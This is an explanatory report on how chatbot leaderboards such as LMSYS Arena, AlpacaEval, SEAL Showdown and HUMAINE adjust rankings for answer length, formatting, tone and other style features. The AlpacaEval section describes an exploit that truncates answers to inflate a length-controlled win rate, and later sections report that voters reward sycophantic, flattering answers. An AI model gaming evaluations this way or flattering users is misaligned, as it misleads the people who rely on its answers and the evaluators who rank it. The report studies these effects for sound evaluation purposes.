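Analysts should measure an answer's features from the text on the screen when the person voted. In the French data, 11.2% of the conversations continued after the vote. Text written later can't have influenced the vote, but the vote may have influenced the later text, for instance if the user asks the winner for more detail. If the analyst counted that detail, the winning answer would look long because it had won. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore rebuilt each conversation as it stood at the vote.

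They also removed hidden reasoning. Some models write a long chain of thought before the final answer, and the published data may store both in the same field. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, a program measuring the length of that field would count 3,050 tokens, though the voter saw only 50.

A measure of vocabulary variety can mislead even when it is applied to the right text. The usual measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words such as "the" and "is" recur. Suppose each 50-word half of a 100-word answer contains 40 different words, and 20 of the 40 in the second half also appear in the first. The ratio is 40/50, or 0.80, after 50 words and 60/100, or 0.60, after 100, although the writing has not become less varied.

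The moving-average type-token ratio avoids this by calculating the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on, then averaging the results. In the example it stays at 0.80 however long the answer becomes. In the French data, an increase of one standard deviation in the ordinary ratio was associated with 26.3% lower odds of winning, while the same increase in the moving average was associated with 16.8% higher odds. An analyst with only the ordinary ratio might have concluded that voters dislike a varied vocabulary, when much of that coefficient probably reflects a preference for longer answers.

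The moving average can't be computed for answers shorter than the window, which excluded 4.9% of the French answers. It also rises with technical terms and names, so it may partly measure how specific an answer is. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalized words, as a rough way of removing names, the association with winning fell from 16.8% to 13.3%.

### Putting differences on a scale

The regression needs one number for how much two answers differ in each feature. If a and b are the lengths of the two answers and σ is the standard deviation of a − b over all comparisons, the main options are:

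relative difference = (a − b) / (a + b)

raw standardized difference = (a − b) / σ

tanh difference = tanh((a − b) / σ)

The arena uses the relative difference and then standardizes it. Zilinskas and colleagues use the raw standardized difference, and AlpacaEval uses the version with tanh, an S-shaped function that barely changes small numbers but levels off at 1 and −1. All three measures are zero when the answers are equally long and change sign when the answers swap places. The table compares them for an imaginary dataset in which σ is 400 tokens.

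| Lengths in tokens | Relative | Raw standardized | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,300 and 500 | 0.44 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| 2,100 and 500 | 0.62 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

LMSYS uses the first two pairs to justify its choice. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, but a reader would barely notice the difference between 500 and 520. The relative difference is 17 times larger for the short pair, while the other two formulas give both pairs the same value. Dubois and colleagues instead wanted extra length to bring sharply diminishing returns. The tanh value is almost the same whether an answer is 800 or 1,600 tokens longer than its rival, whereas the raw difference doubles.

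Each formula rests on an assumption about how people react to length, which can be tested against their votes. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This favours the relative difference in length over the raw difference that Zilinskas and colleagues used.

The relative difference works less well for features that many answers lack. One heading against none gives (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, the largest possible value. Twenty against none also gives 1, while twenty against ten gives only 0.33. If neither answer has a heading, the formula divides zero by zero, and the analyst has to set the result to zero. With raw counts, by contrast, a few answers with hundreds of list items can dominate the estimate. In their larger models, Zilinskas and colleagues limit this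 by capping the most extreme 1% of differences at each end.

Style coefficients from different sites are therefore hard to compare. LMSYS reported a length coefficient of 0.249 in 2024, or 28% higher odds for each standard deviation of the relative difference. The French estimate is 8.3% for each standard deviation of the raw difference, in a regression that also includes vocabulary and readability. Because the two estimates were measured differently, the smaller French figure does not show that French voters care less about length.

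### The arena's sentiment adjustment

The features that the arena added in April 2025 included emoji, which are easy to count, and tone, which requires judgement. To measure tone, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and assign the chatbot's replies one of five labels. The labels were "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful), "positive" (friendly and supportive), "neutral" (calm and factual), "negative" (slightly dismissive or critical) and "very negative" (strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic). They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation.

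Another copy of the post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, includes a sample answer for each label, and these suggest that the labels capture more than tone. The "very negative" sample replies to a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It explains that this never happened and could not, then calls the question nonsense. The last remark is rude, but the rest is correct, and it is hard to contradict a user's premise without sounding a little negative. If plain corrections often receive this label, the tone coefficients partly measure how voters feel about being corrected.

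Chen and colleagues fitted the regression once with all the style features and once with only emoji and tone.

| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | |
| Headings | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
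| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, about eight times that of headings. Every answer has exactly one tone, so only the differences between tone coefficients are meaningful. Warm answers do better than neutral ones, and mildly negative answers do worst. Controlling for length and formatting reduces the gap between the "very positive" and "neutral" coefficients from 0.088 to 0.054, which suggests that enthusiastic answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

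Tone looks much more powerful in the simple win rates than in the coefficients. Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time. The 64% win rate is 0.56 in log-odds, about ten times the gap between the two coefficients. The arena standardizes its style features, so the numbers may not be on quite the same scale, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Most of the advantage of very positive answers probably comes from the models that write them and from other features that go with a positive tone.

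When the regression controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone together, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer manner, rose. Maverick's many emoji probably did not cause its fall. The emoji coefficient is slightly negative, so controlling for emoji alone should have helped Maverick. Because the regression controlled for all these features at once, the fall may reflect Maverick's long answers and heavy formatting as well as its tone.

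## Fitting a style-adjusted ranking

Once analysts have chosen their style features and scaled the differences, they can fit the adjusted ranking with a single logistic regression. This regression adds a few columns to the one behind the raw ranking, and it gives a score for every model and a coefficient for every style feature.

### Setting up the regression

Imagine an arena with three models, A, B and C, that adjusts only for length. Each vote becomes one row of a table.

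| Vote | A | B | C | Length difference | Left answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on the left, B on the right | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.2 | 1 |
| C on the left, A on the right | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B on the left, C on the right | 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.3 | 1 |

The model columns work as they do in a raw ranking. The length column holds the left answer's length minus the right answer's, in standard deviations. In the second row, C's answer was half a standard deviation shorter than A's and lost. The analyst can also adjust for headings, lists and bold text by adding a column for each. Arena gives the ease of adding features as one reason it uses the Bradley-Terry model.

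The regression then predicts each vote from the two models and the style differences:

log-odds that the left answer wins = (β_left − β_right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

The β's are the model coefficients, the z's are the style differences and the γ's are the style coefficients. A program fits the β's and γ's by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to the actual result, averaged over all votes. If the regression gave the left answer a 90% chance of winning, the value for that vote is 0.11 if the left answer wins and 2.30 if it loses.

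The regression can separate a model's strength from its wordiness only because the length of its answers varies. If A's answers were always exactly one standard deviation longer than every other model's, the length column would duplicate A's column, and we couldn't tell which explained A's wins, however many votes we collected. In practice A writes a long answer to one prompt and a short one to another, so the regression can compare how often A wins in each case.

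Including the model columns also changes the style coefficients. In the French government's arena, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning without the model columns and 11.0% higher odds with them. Much of the larger figure arose because models that use more bold text also win more often, for whatever reason.

Analysts must also decide how to treat ties. Zilinskas and colleagues drop them, while Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) counts each tie as half a win for both models. Counting half-wins pulls the scores closer together, because two models that often tie look evenly matched.

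Analysts must also choose how much each vote should count. New models have fewer votes than old ones, and an arena can't collect more votes on a model it has retired. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted comparisons in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that the most common pairings don't dominate the fit.

### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer. A's raw lead is 0.405 in log-odds, or 70 rating points. In 2024 LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249 for the arena. With that coefficient, one standard deviation of extra length accounts for 0.249 of A's lead:

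0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156

At equal length, A's predicted win rate is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−0.156), or about 54%, and its lead is 0.156 × 174, or 27 points. The other 43 points of its unadjusted lead are associated with length.

This subtraction is only approximate, because win rates do not average the way log-odds do. Suppose A's answers are two standard deviations longer than B's for half of the prompts and equally long for the rest, which still makes them one standard deviation longer on average. With the same coefficients, A wins 65.8% of the votes where its answer is longer and 53.9% of the others, or 59.8% overall. Subtracting 0.249 from the log-odds of 59.8% gives a lead of 26 points, but the true lead at equal length is 27. The error is tiny here but grows with the size of the style coefficient and the variation in style.

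An analyst who wants adjusted scores has to refit the whole regression, because subtracting a length bonus from published ratings also leaves out the effect of other models. B's score depends on its votes against C, and adding a length column changes the interpretation of those votes too.

### From scores to intervals and ranks

Analysts usually estimate the precision of the coefficients with the bootstrap. From a dataset of 100,000 votes, a program draws 100,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It refits the regression to this new dataset and records every coefficient. Zilinskas and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the 1,000 values for a coefficient gives its 95% confidence interval.

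The calculation treats every vote as independent. Two hundred votes from one person count as if they came from 200 people, which makes the intervals too narrow. Zilinskas and colleagues could not test for this because the French data contain no user identifiers. They resampled whole weeks instead of single votes, which made little difference. Heavy voters are less of a concern in Scale AI's data, where users with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the total.

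Arena stopped bootstrapping its confidence intervals in July 2025. It now calculates them from a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave almost the same results with far less computation. Arena also introduced new weights at the same time, and these made the intervals wider.

Wider intervals produce more tied ranks. Scale AI ranks a model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. A model with many close rivals can therefore share a high rank with them and then drop many places after a modest loss of points.

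### The arena's adjustment since 2024

LMSYS fitted its 2024 adjustment three times, once with length alone, once with the three markdown features and once with all four.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length is by far the strongest feature. One standard deviation of length adds 43 rating points, compared with about 5 for lists. The coefficient on lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to have more list items and the list coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. Adding markdown to a regression that already contains length barely changes the length coefficient.

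The next table gives the ranks of some of the models that moved, and of the leader, which didn't.

| Model | Raw | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini's fall of twelve places is less dramatic than it looks because many of the scores around it were close, with five models sharing sixth place in the raw ranking. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it ranked sixth overall before and after the full adjustment, and on difficult prompts it rose from fourth to third. Claude 3 Opus rose much more on difficult prompts, from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

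Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS adjusted for markdown alone but only two when it adjusted for length alone, even though length has the largest coefficient. The effect on a model depends on the coefficient times the usual difference between that model's style and its opponents'. Opus's responses probably had much less markdown than its opponents' but were not much shorter. The markdown coefficients are also larger when the regression leaves out length.

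*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking began as an option and has been the default view of the arena's main text leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's public log of method changes starts two months later, so it does not cover the switch.

The regression still has the same basic form. LMArena has published its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, which fits a Bradley-Terry model and, for the adjusted rankings, a version with extra features. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check the method and run it on the public data but can't reproduce the full ranking.

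### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

LMSYS borrowed the idea of adjusting by regression from the work of Dubois and colleagues on AlpacaEval, the benchmark with an LLM judge and a fixed baseline. Their equation has three terms. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, it is:

log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh((length_m − length_b) / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × δ_x

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general strength, like β_A − β_B in the arena. In the length term, φ_m is the length coefficient and σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In this term, δ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly that difficulty affects the result for this pair of models.

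After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win probability for every instruction. The average is the length-controlled win rate. Suppose that for one instruction the model term is −0.8, the length term is +0.4 and the instruction term is +0.2. The sum is −0.2, which gives the model a 45% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.6 and the chance drops to 35%.

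The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, because all three terms are zero. If the model and the baseline swap places, every term changes sign, so a score of 35% becomes 65%. Dubois and colleagues considered these properties an advantage over simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, which usually lack them.

The arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, but AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each. Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions from all the models together. They then hold those values fixed and fit the remaining coefficients one model at a time, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

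But a separate coefficient for each model creates a loophole. A developer could cut all of a model's answers to a few characters except the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the shortened answers' losses to their length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the altered answers won only 3.7% of comparisons but had a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%.

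Their remedy is regularization, a penalty on large length coefficients that makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and use length to explain only what remains. This cut the win rate of the altered answers to 12.2% and had almost no effect on untampered models. However, the exploit still more than triples the raw score.

The adjustment did better in the verbosity test, in which Dubois and colleagues asked the same models for concise or detailed answers. The table gives win rates in per cent.

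| Model | Win rate | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral | Adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition. A request for more detail raised its raw win rate by 14.3 points but its adjusted win rate by only 1.6. Mixtral's adjusted scores hardly change. The adjustment worked less well for Claude 2.1, narrowing the gap between its concise and detailed answers only from 15.2 points to 12.1. Even after adjustment, Claude 2.1 ranks above or below Mixtral depending on how the request is worded.

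On the leaderboard, the adjustment favoured models that wrote short answers. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest falls were among open models trained on preferences. One of these, from Snorkel, wrote answers about 28% longer than the baseline's and fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length. The adjusted ranking also agreed more closely with the arena's.

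They compared their regression with two simpler corrections. One averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. The truncation trick raised this score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, because a model with very few answers in one group can get an extreme win rate there. The other correction divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised this score by only 3.6 points, but the score varied more than the regression's when models were asked for brief or detailed answers.

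### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI published its own adjusted ranking in September 2025. The company collects votes during ordinary conversations on its chat site, which occasionally shows the user two anonymous answers, one from the model already in use and one from another model. People may favour the model they have been talking to, so the regression has a column that marks which answer came from that model. It also has columns for differences in length, markdown and loading time. Scale AI uses raw differences, such as 300 tokens or four markdown elements, whereas the arena uses relative ones.

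Adjusting for one feature at a time shows which one moves each model.

| Model | Raw | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google's two Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average and lost the most from the length adjustment. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the raw ranking but finished 53 points behind GPT-5 Chat in the adjusted one. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it replies and so takes longer, dropped from second to seventh when Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone.

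The separate changes in rank don't add up to the combined change. Adjusting for markdown alone raised o3 to fifth, but adjusting for loading time or length lowered it, and including all three features in the regression returned it to ninth, its raw rank. A reader who saw only the raw and final ranks would conclude that style made no difference to o3, when several effects had cancelled out.

### How much length is worth on different sites

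Estimates of the reward for length range from a large bonus to a slight penalty. Two come from more recent projects with quite different voters.

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a language-modelling conference and to a website compared the chatbots, the agents used the votes to train new versions, and people voted again. To adjust for style, the researchers fitted a regression with the arena's four original features and its formula for relative differences. In the first round, a version trained by NVIDIA, which made the base model, scored 1,182 points, and the best agent's version scored 1,161. After style adjustment the two were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

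In *The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, analyses votes from its own study. Members of the general public in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and then compared them. A language model scored the conversations for verbosity and other qualities, and Prolific related these scores to 49,383 votes on 51 models.

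| Dataset | Measure of length | Published estimate | Change in odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | Relative difference in tokens, per standard deviation | Coefficient 0.249 | +28% |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Difference of 2,000 tokens | Wins 67% when longer, 20% when shorter | No adjusted figure |
| French arena, 2026 | Raw difference in tokens, per standard deviation | Odds +8.3% | +8.3% |
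| HUMAINE, 2026 | Verbosity score from a language model, per standard deviation | Odds ratio 0.96 | −4% |
| RSI Arena, first round, 2026 | Relative difference in tokens, per standard deviation | Coefficient 0.169 | +18% |
| RSI Arena, second round, 2026 | Relative difference in tokens, per standard deviation | Coefficient 0.394 | +48% |

Only the 2024 arena and RSI Arena use the same formula, and even their coefficients are not in quite the same unit, because they are measured per standard deviation, which depends on the models being compared. Suppose a relative length difference of 1 is worth 0.83 in log-odds to voters on both sites. If the standard deviation of the relative difference is 0.30 on one site and 0.45 on the other, the published coefficients will be 0.249 and 0.374. The second is 50% larger, even though voters on both sites care equally about length.

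The SEAL figures are unadjusted win rates. The French estimate comes from a regression with twelve other features, which account for some of the effect that a smaller regression would attribute to length. Adjusting for all thirteen features still moved 36 of the 116 models in the French data by at least ten places.

Prolific's estimate differs most from the others because it doesn't count tokens. Instead, a language model scores verbosity, and it may give a high score to 100 words where 20 would do and a low one to 800 words that are all needed. Its scores barely correlated with how well the answers met the user's goal. The odds ratio of 0.96 therefore probably reflects padding more than length. Prolific interprets it to mean that people reward information, not word count, and many participants did complain about "walls of text". A regression on token counts from the same votes might still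 have found a preference for longer answers.

Some of the variation is probably chance. RSI Arena had only 795 usable votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The 95% interval for its length coefficient is −0.036 to 0.370 in the first round and 0.242 to 0.559 in the second. Both intervals contain the arena's 0.249. The difference between the two rounds is 0.225 with a standard error of about 0.13, so it could easily have arisen without a change in taste. The coefficient on bold text went from 0.223 to −0.007 between the rounds, which also suggests a lot of noise.

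The reward for length may also vary, and the typical length of the answers is one likely reason. A 500-token answer probably explains something that a 60-token answer leaves out, but if the two answers have 1,000 and 1,440 tokens, the extra 440 may be repetition. In RSI Arena's first round, one model's median answer was 61 tokens and another's was 519. The longer answer won 57% of decisive votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. In the French arena, the median answer had 691 tokens, and the reward for length was much smaller among the longer answers.

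Users also differ in how much detail they need. Conference visitors testing an experimental chatbot may ask questions that need a full explanation, while someone asking how long to boil an egg needs only a short answer. The interface could matter too, since a narrow column might make long answers tiring to read. Prolific's participants judged the models on task performance, communication style, ease of interaction and trust as well as choosing a winner, which may have made them less inclined to reward an answer for its length. None of these projects varied the interface while keeping the users and models the same, so the interface's effect remains a guess. The arena redesigned its site in May 2025, and LMArena found its style coefficients fairly stable between April and July, so that redesign seems to have made little difference.

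An analyst who sets up a new arena should therefore estimate the length coefficient from its own votes, as Huang and colleagues did for each round. Using the arena's coefficient of 0.249 would subtract 43 points from a model's score for every standard deviation of extra length, even if the new site's voters had not rewarded that length.

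## Breaking preferences down into many attributes

Adjusting for length and markdown leaves everything else about an answer in the model coefficient. A model with a high adjusted score may be accurate, or it may just flatter people. To find out which, an analyst can score every answer on many attributes, including substantive ones, and estimate how much each one counts:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

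Here a₁ and b₁ are the two answers' scores on the first attribute, and w₁ is its weight. The equation has the same form as the one for style adjustment, but the analyst now wants the weights instead of the model coefficients. Including completeness keeps its effect from inflating the weight on length. However, a program can't score completeness by counting, as it can with headings.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early analysis of this kind, compared the preferences of people with those of 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own views and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. The arena's list of style features includes none of these.

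### Where the scores come from

The most direct way to get attribute scores is to ask the voter. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, participants compare the models on four qualities and also pick an overall winner. The weakness is that the same person supplies both the attribute scores and the vote.

A language model can instead score the answers, on far more attributes than a volunteer would be willing to. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a set of 87. In all 17 of its datasets, the more correct answer was the labelled winner more than half the time. Verbosity was much less consistent, with the wordier answer matching the label 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. This is partly because the datasets differ in how their makers paired the answers and what the labels were meant to reward. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) also found that correctness was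 among the best predictors of which written explanations people preferred, along with completeness.

Both methods find only what somebody thought to ask about. A third approach extracts the attributes from the answers themselves.

### Discovering attributes with a sparse autoencoder

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for breaking preferences down into many attributes and applied it to seven public preference datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

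The method starts with an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A program computes an embedding for each of two answers, A and B, and subtracts B's numbers from A's. The result describes how the answers differ, but a reader can't interpret any single number in it.

The next step is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses this difference into 32 features and then approximately reconstructs the difference from them. It does not use the votes. On average, only four of the 32 features may be nonzero per pair. This limit pushes the network towards features that each capture one common way two answers differ. For two replies about a weekend in Rome, feature 7 might be +2.1, feature 19 might be −1.4, two others might be small and the rest zero. A positive value means answer A has more of the feature.

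To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of that feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits each description better, if either does. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test in a typical dataset. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to compress data, only about five passed.

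Finally, a logistic regression relates each named feature z to the votes, with the difference in word count as a control:

log-odds that people prefer A = α + β × z + γ × (words in A − words in B)

Movva and colleagues convert β into the change in A's predicted win rate when the feature is stronger in A instead of B, for responses of equal length. The table gives some results in percentage points. Community Alignment and PRISM are datasets of conversations about values and opinions, and HH-RLHF is an older dataset from Anthropic.

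| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

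Refusals lost models more votes on Arena than formatting won them, and a regression that controlled only for length and markdown would have left that effect in the model coefficients. In most of the pairs with the largest values for refusal, one model had refused a toxic request and the other had carried it out. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on 1,000 of these pairs and recalculated the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50. This shows that a single attribute outside the usual list of style features can move models a long way, but the new ranking no longer describes what users prefer, because reversing a vote replaces the voter's judgement with the analyst's.

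The sustainability result shows how a feature's name can mislead. Three-quarters of the people who voted in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is unlikely to explain their votes against sustainability. In the pairs, users had asked what to wear to a formal event or how to build a website, and the losing answers brought up renting clothes or hosting the site on renewable energy, so users probably rejected them as irrelevant.

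A dataset can also reveal a preference for an attribute only if its answers differ in that attribute. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which differ in tone and in how readily they refuse. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with different values, so the style is fairly constant and the content varies. Even when two datasets measure the same feature, its weights may have opposite signs, as with an informal tone, which people preferred on Arena but not in PRISM.

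### How far to trust the discovered features

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the features predict votes. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model that was trained on the same votes and can use anything in the text averaged 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

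Some of the people in Community Alignment also wrote down their reasons. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the person's stated reason 60.4% of the time, according to a language model that compared them. With four inactive features chosen at random, at least one matched 33.3% of the time, so a good part of the agreement comes from descriptions broad enough to fit many reasons. A second run with a different random seed or embedding gave fairly similar features.

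The main gap is correctness. Embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right, which is one reason Movva and colleagues removed the questions where correctness matters most. Their method therefore can't estimate how much voters reward accuracy or compare that with the +19 for markdown.

The regression also doesn't control for which model wrote each response. If strong models use more markdown, some of the 19 points attributed to markdown are due to those models' other strengths, as happened with bold text in the French arena.

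### HUMAINE's weights

Prolific has estimated feature weights both pooled across models and within models. By June 2026, HUMAINE had collected 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, and a language model had scored the conversations on fourteen features. The table gives odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature. The pooled ratios don't account for which models wrote the answers, while the within-model ratios come from a regression that includes model columns.

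| Feature | Pooled | Within models |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with them or praising them without good reason. Between evenly matched models, the odds ratio of 1.28 for substance raises the win rate from 50% to 56%, and the ratio of 1.12 for sycophancy raises it to 53%, so voters rewarded both, but substance more. Adding the model columns reduced the pooled effect of sycophancy by about 60% and that of substance by 38%, measured in log-odds.

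The pooled ratio for sycophancy is higher than the within-model ratio, which implies that the more sycophantic models tended to be the stronger ones. Prolific attributes the inflated figure to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but if flattering answers came mainly from weak models, they would lose more often and the pooled ratio would be too low. The within-model ratio is also incomplete, because a model that flatters users in every answer may win votes by doing so, and the regression will count those votes towards its model coefficient.

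The name "substance" overstates what the first feature measures. A language model reads the conversation and rates whether the user's goal was met, and it can miss a factual error as easily as the user can. The score also does little to distinguish between answers, at least in an earlier run of the study, where 92.6% of conversations got 4 or 5 out of 5.

Prolific concludes that substance beats surface by about 2.5 to 1. The ratio compares votes where the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering to votes where a less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Judging by the shares Prolific gives for 2025 and 2026, these two kinds of win make up only about a quarter of the votes, so the ratio describes the clearest cases.

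These results come from a company's report on its own data. A conference paper on HUMAINE, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), covers an earlier run with 28 models and deals mainly with rankings and demographic groups.

### Stuck at 66%

Prolific also tried to predict individual votes from the conversations. Predictors that used length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and a language model's quality scores were right about 66% of the time, and tuning them changed that figure by no more than half a percentage point. Embeddings alone were right 59% of the time. Asking a language model to read both conversations and pick the winner changed the result by about a percentage point.

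Prolific then used a language model to look for attributes missing from its own list. It told the model which answer had won, asked it to explain why, and turned the explanations into features such as "cites named sources" and "commits to a recommendation". When a language model scored the conversations on these features without knowing the winner, adding the scores made the predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model that wrote them knew which answer had won.

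This failure is consistent with the sparse autoencoder's success, because Movva and colleagues extract and name their features before looking at any votes, then test each name on new pairs. An analyst who asks a language model why people preferred the winning responses needs the same safeguards.

An accuracy of 66% is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in another dataset, MT-Bench, using only features of surface form. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the datasets differ, but the MT-Bench result shows that a predictor can be right about two-thirds of the time without measuring substance.

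The remaining third may be noise, or it may depend on something nobody has measured. Prolific plans to find out by showing people the same comparisons twice. If it were all noise, people would repeat their own votes 55% to 66% of the time. The figure would be 55% if every vote had the same 66% chance of going the expected way, since 0.66² + 0.34² is about 0.55. It would be 66% if about a third of votes were certain and the rest were coin flips. If people repeated 80% of their votes, there would still be a good deal to discover.

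### What people ask for and what they reward

Another way to choose attributes is to ask people what matters to them. The PRISM dataset can be used to check their replies against their behaviour. In late 2023 its participants rated the importance of several qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then wrote prompts, saw answers from up to four models at once and rated each answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people.

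They measured twelve features of each text. Seven were proxies for qualities in the survey. For example, similarity between answer and prompt was the proxy for helpfulness. The other five, which were not in the survey, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise the user, and the language of refusals. The regression compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for the model and the answer's position on the screen.

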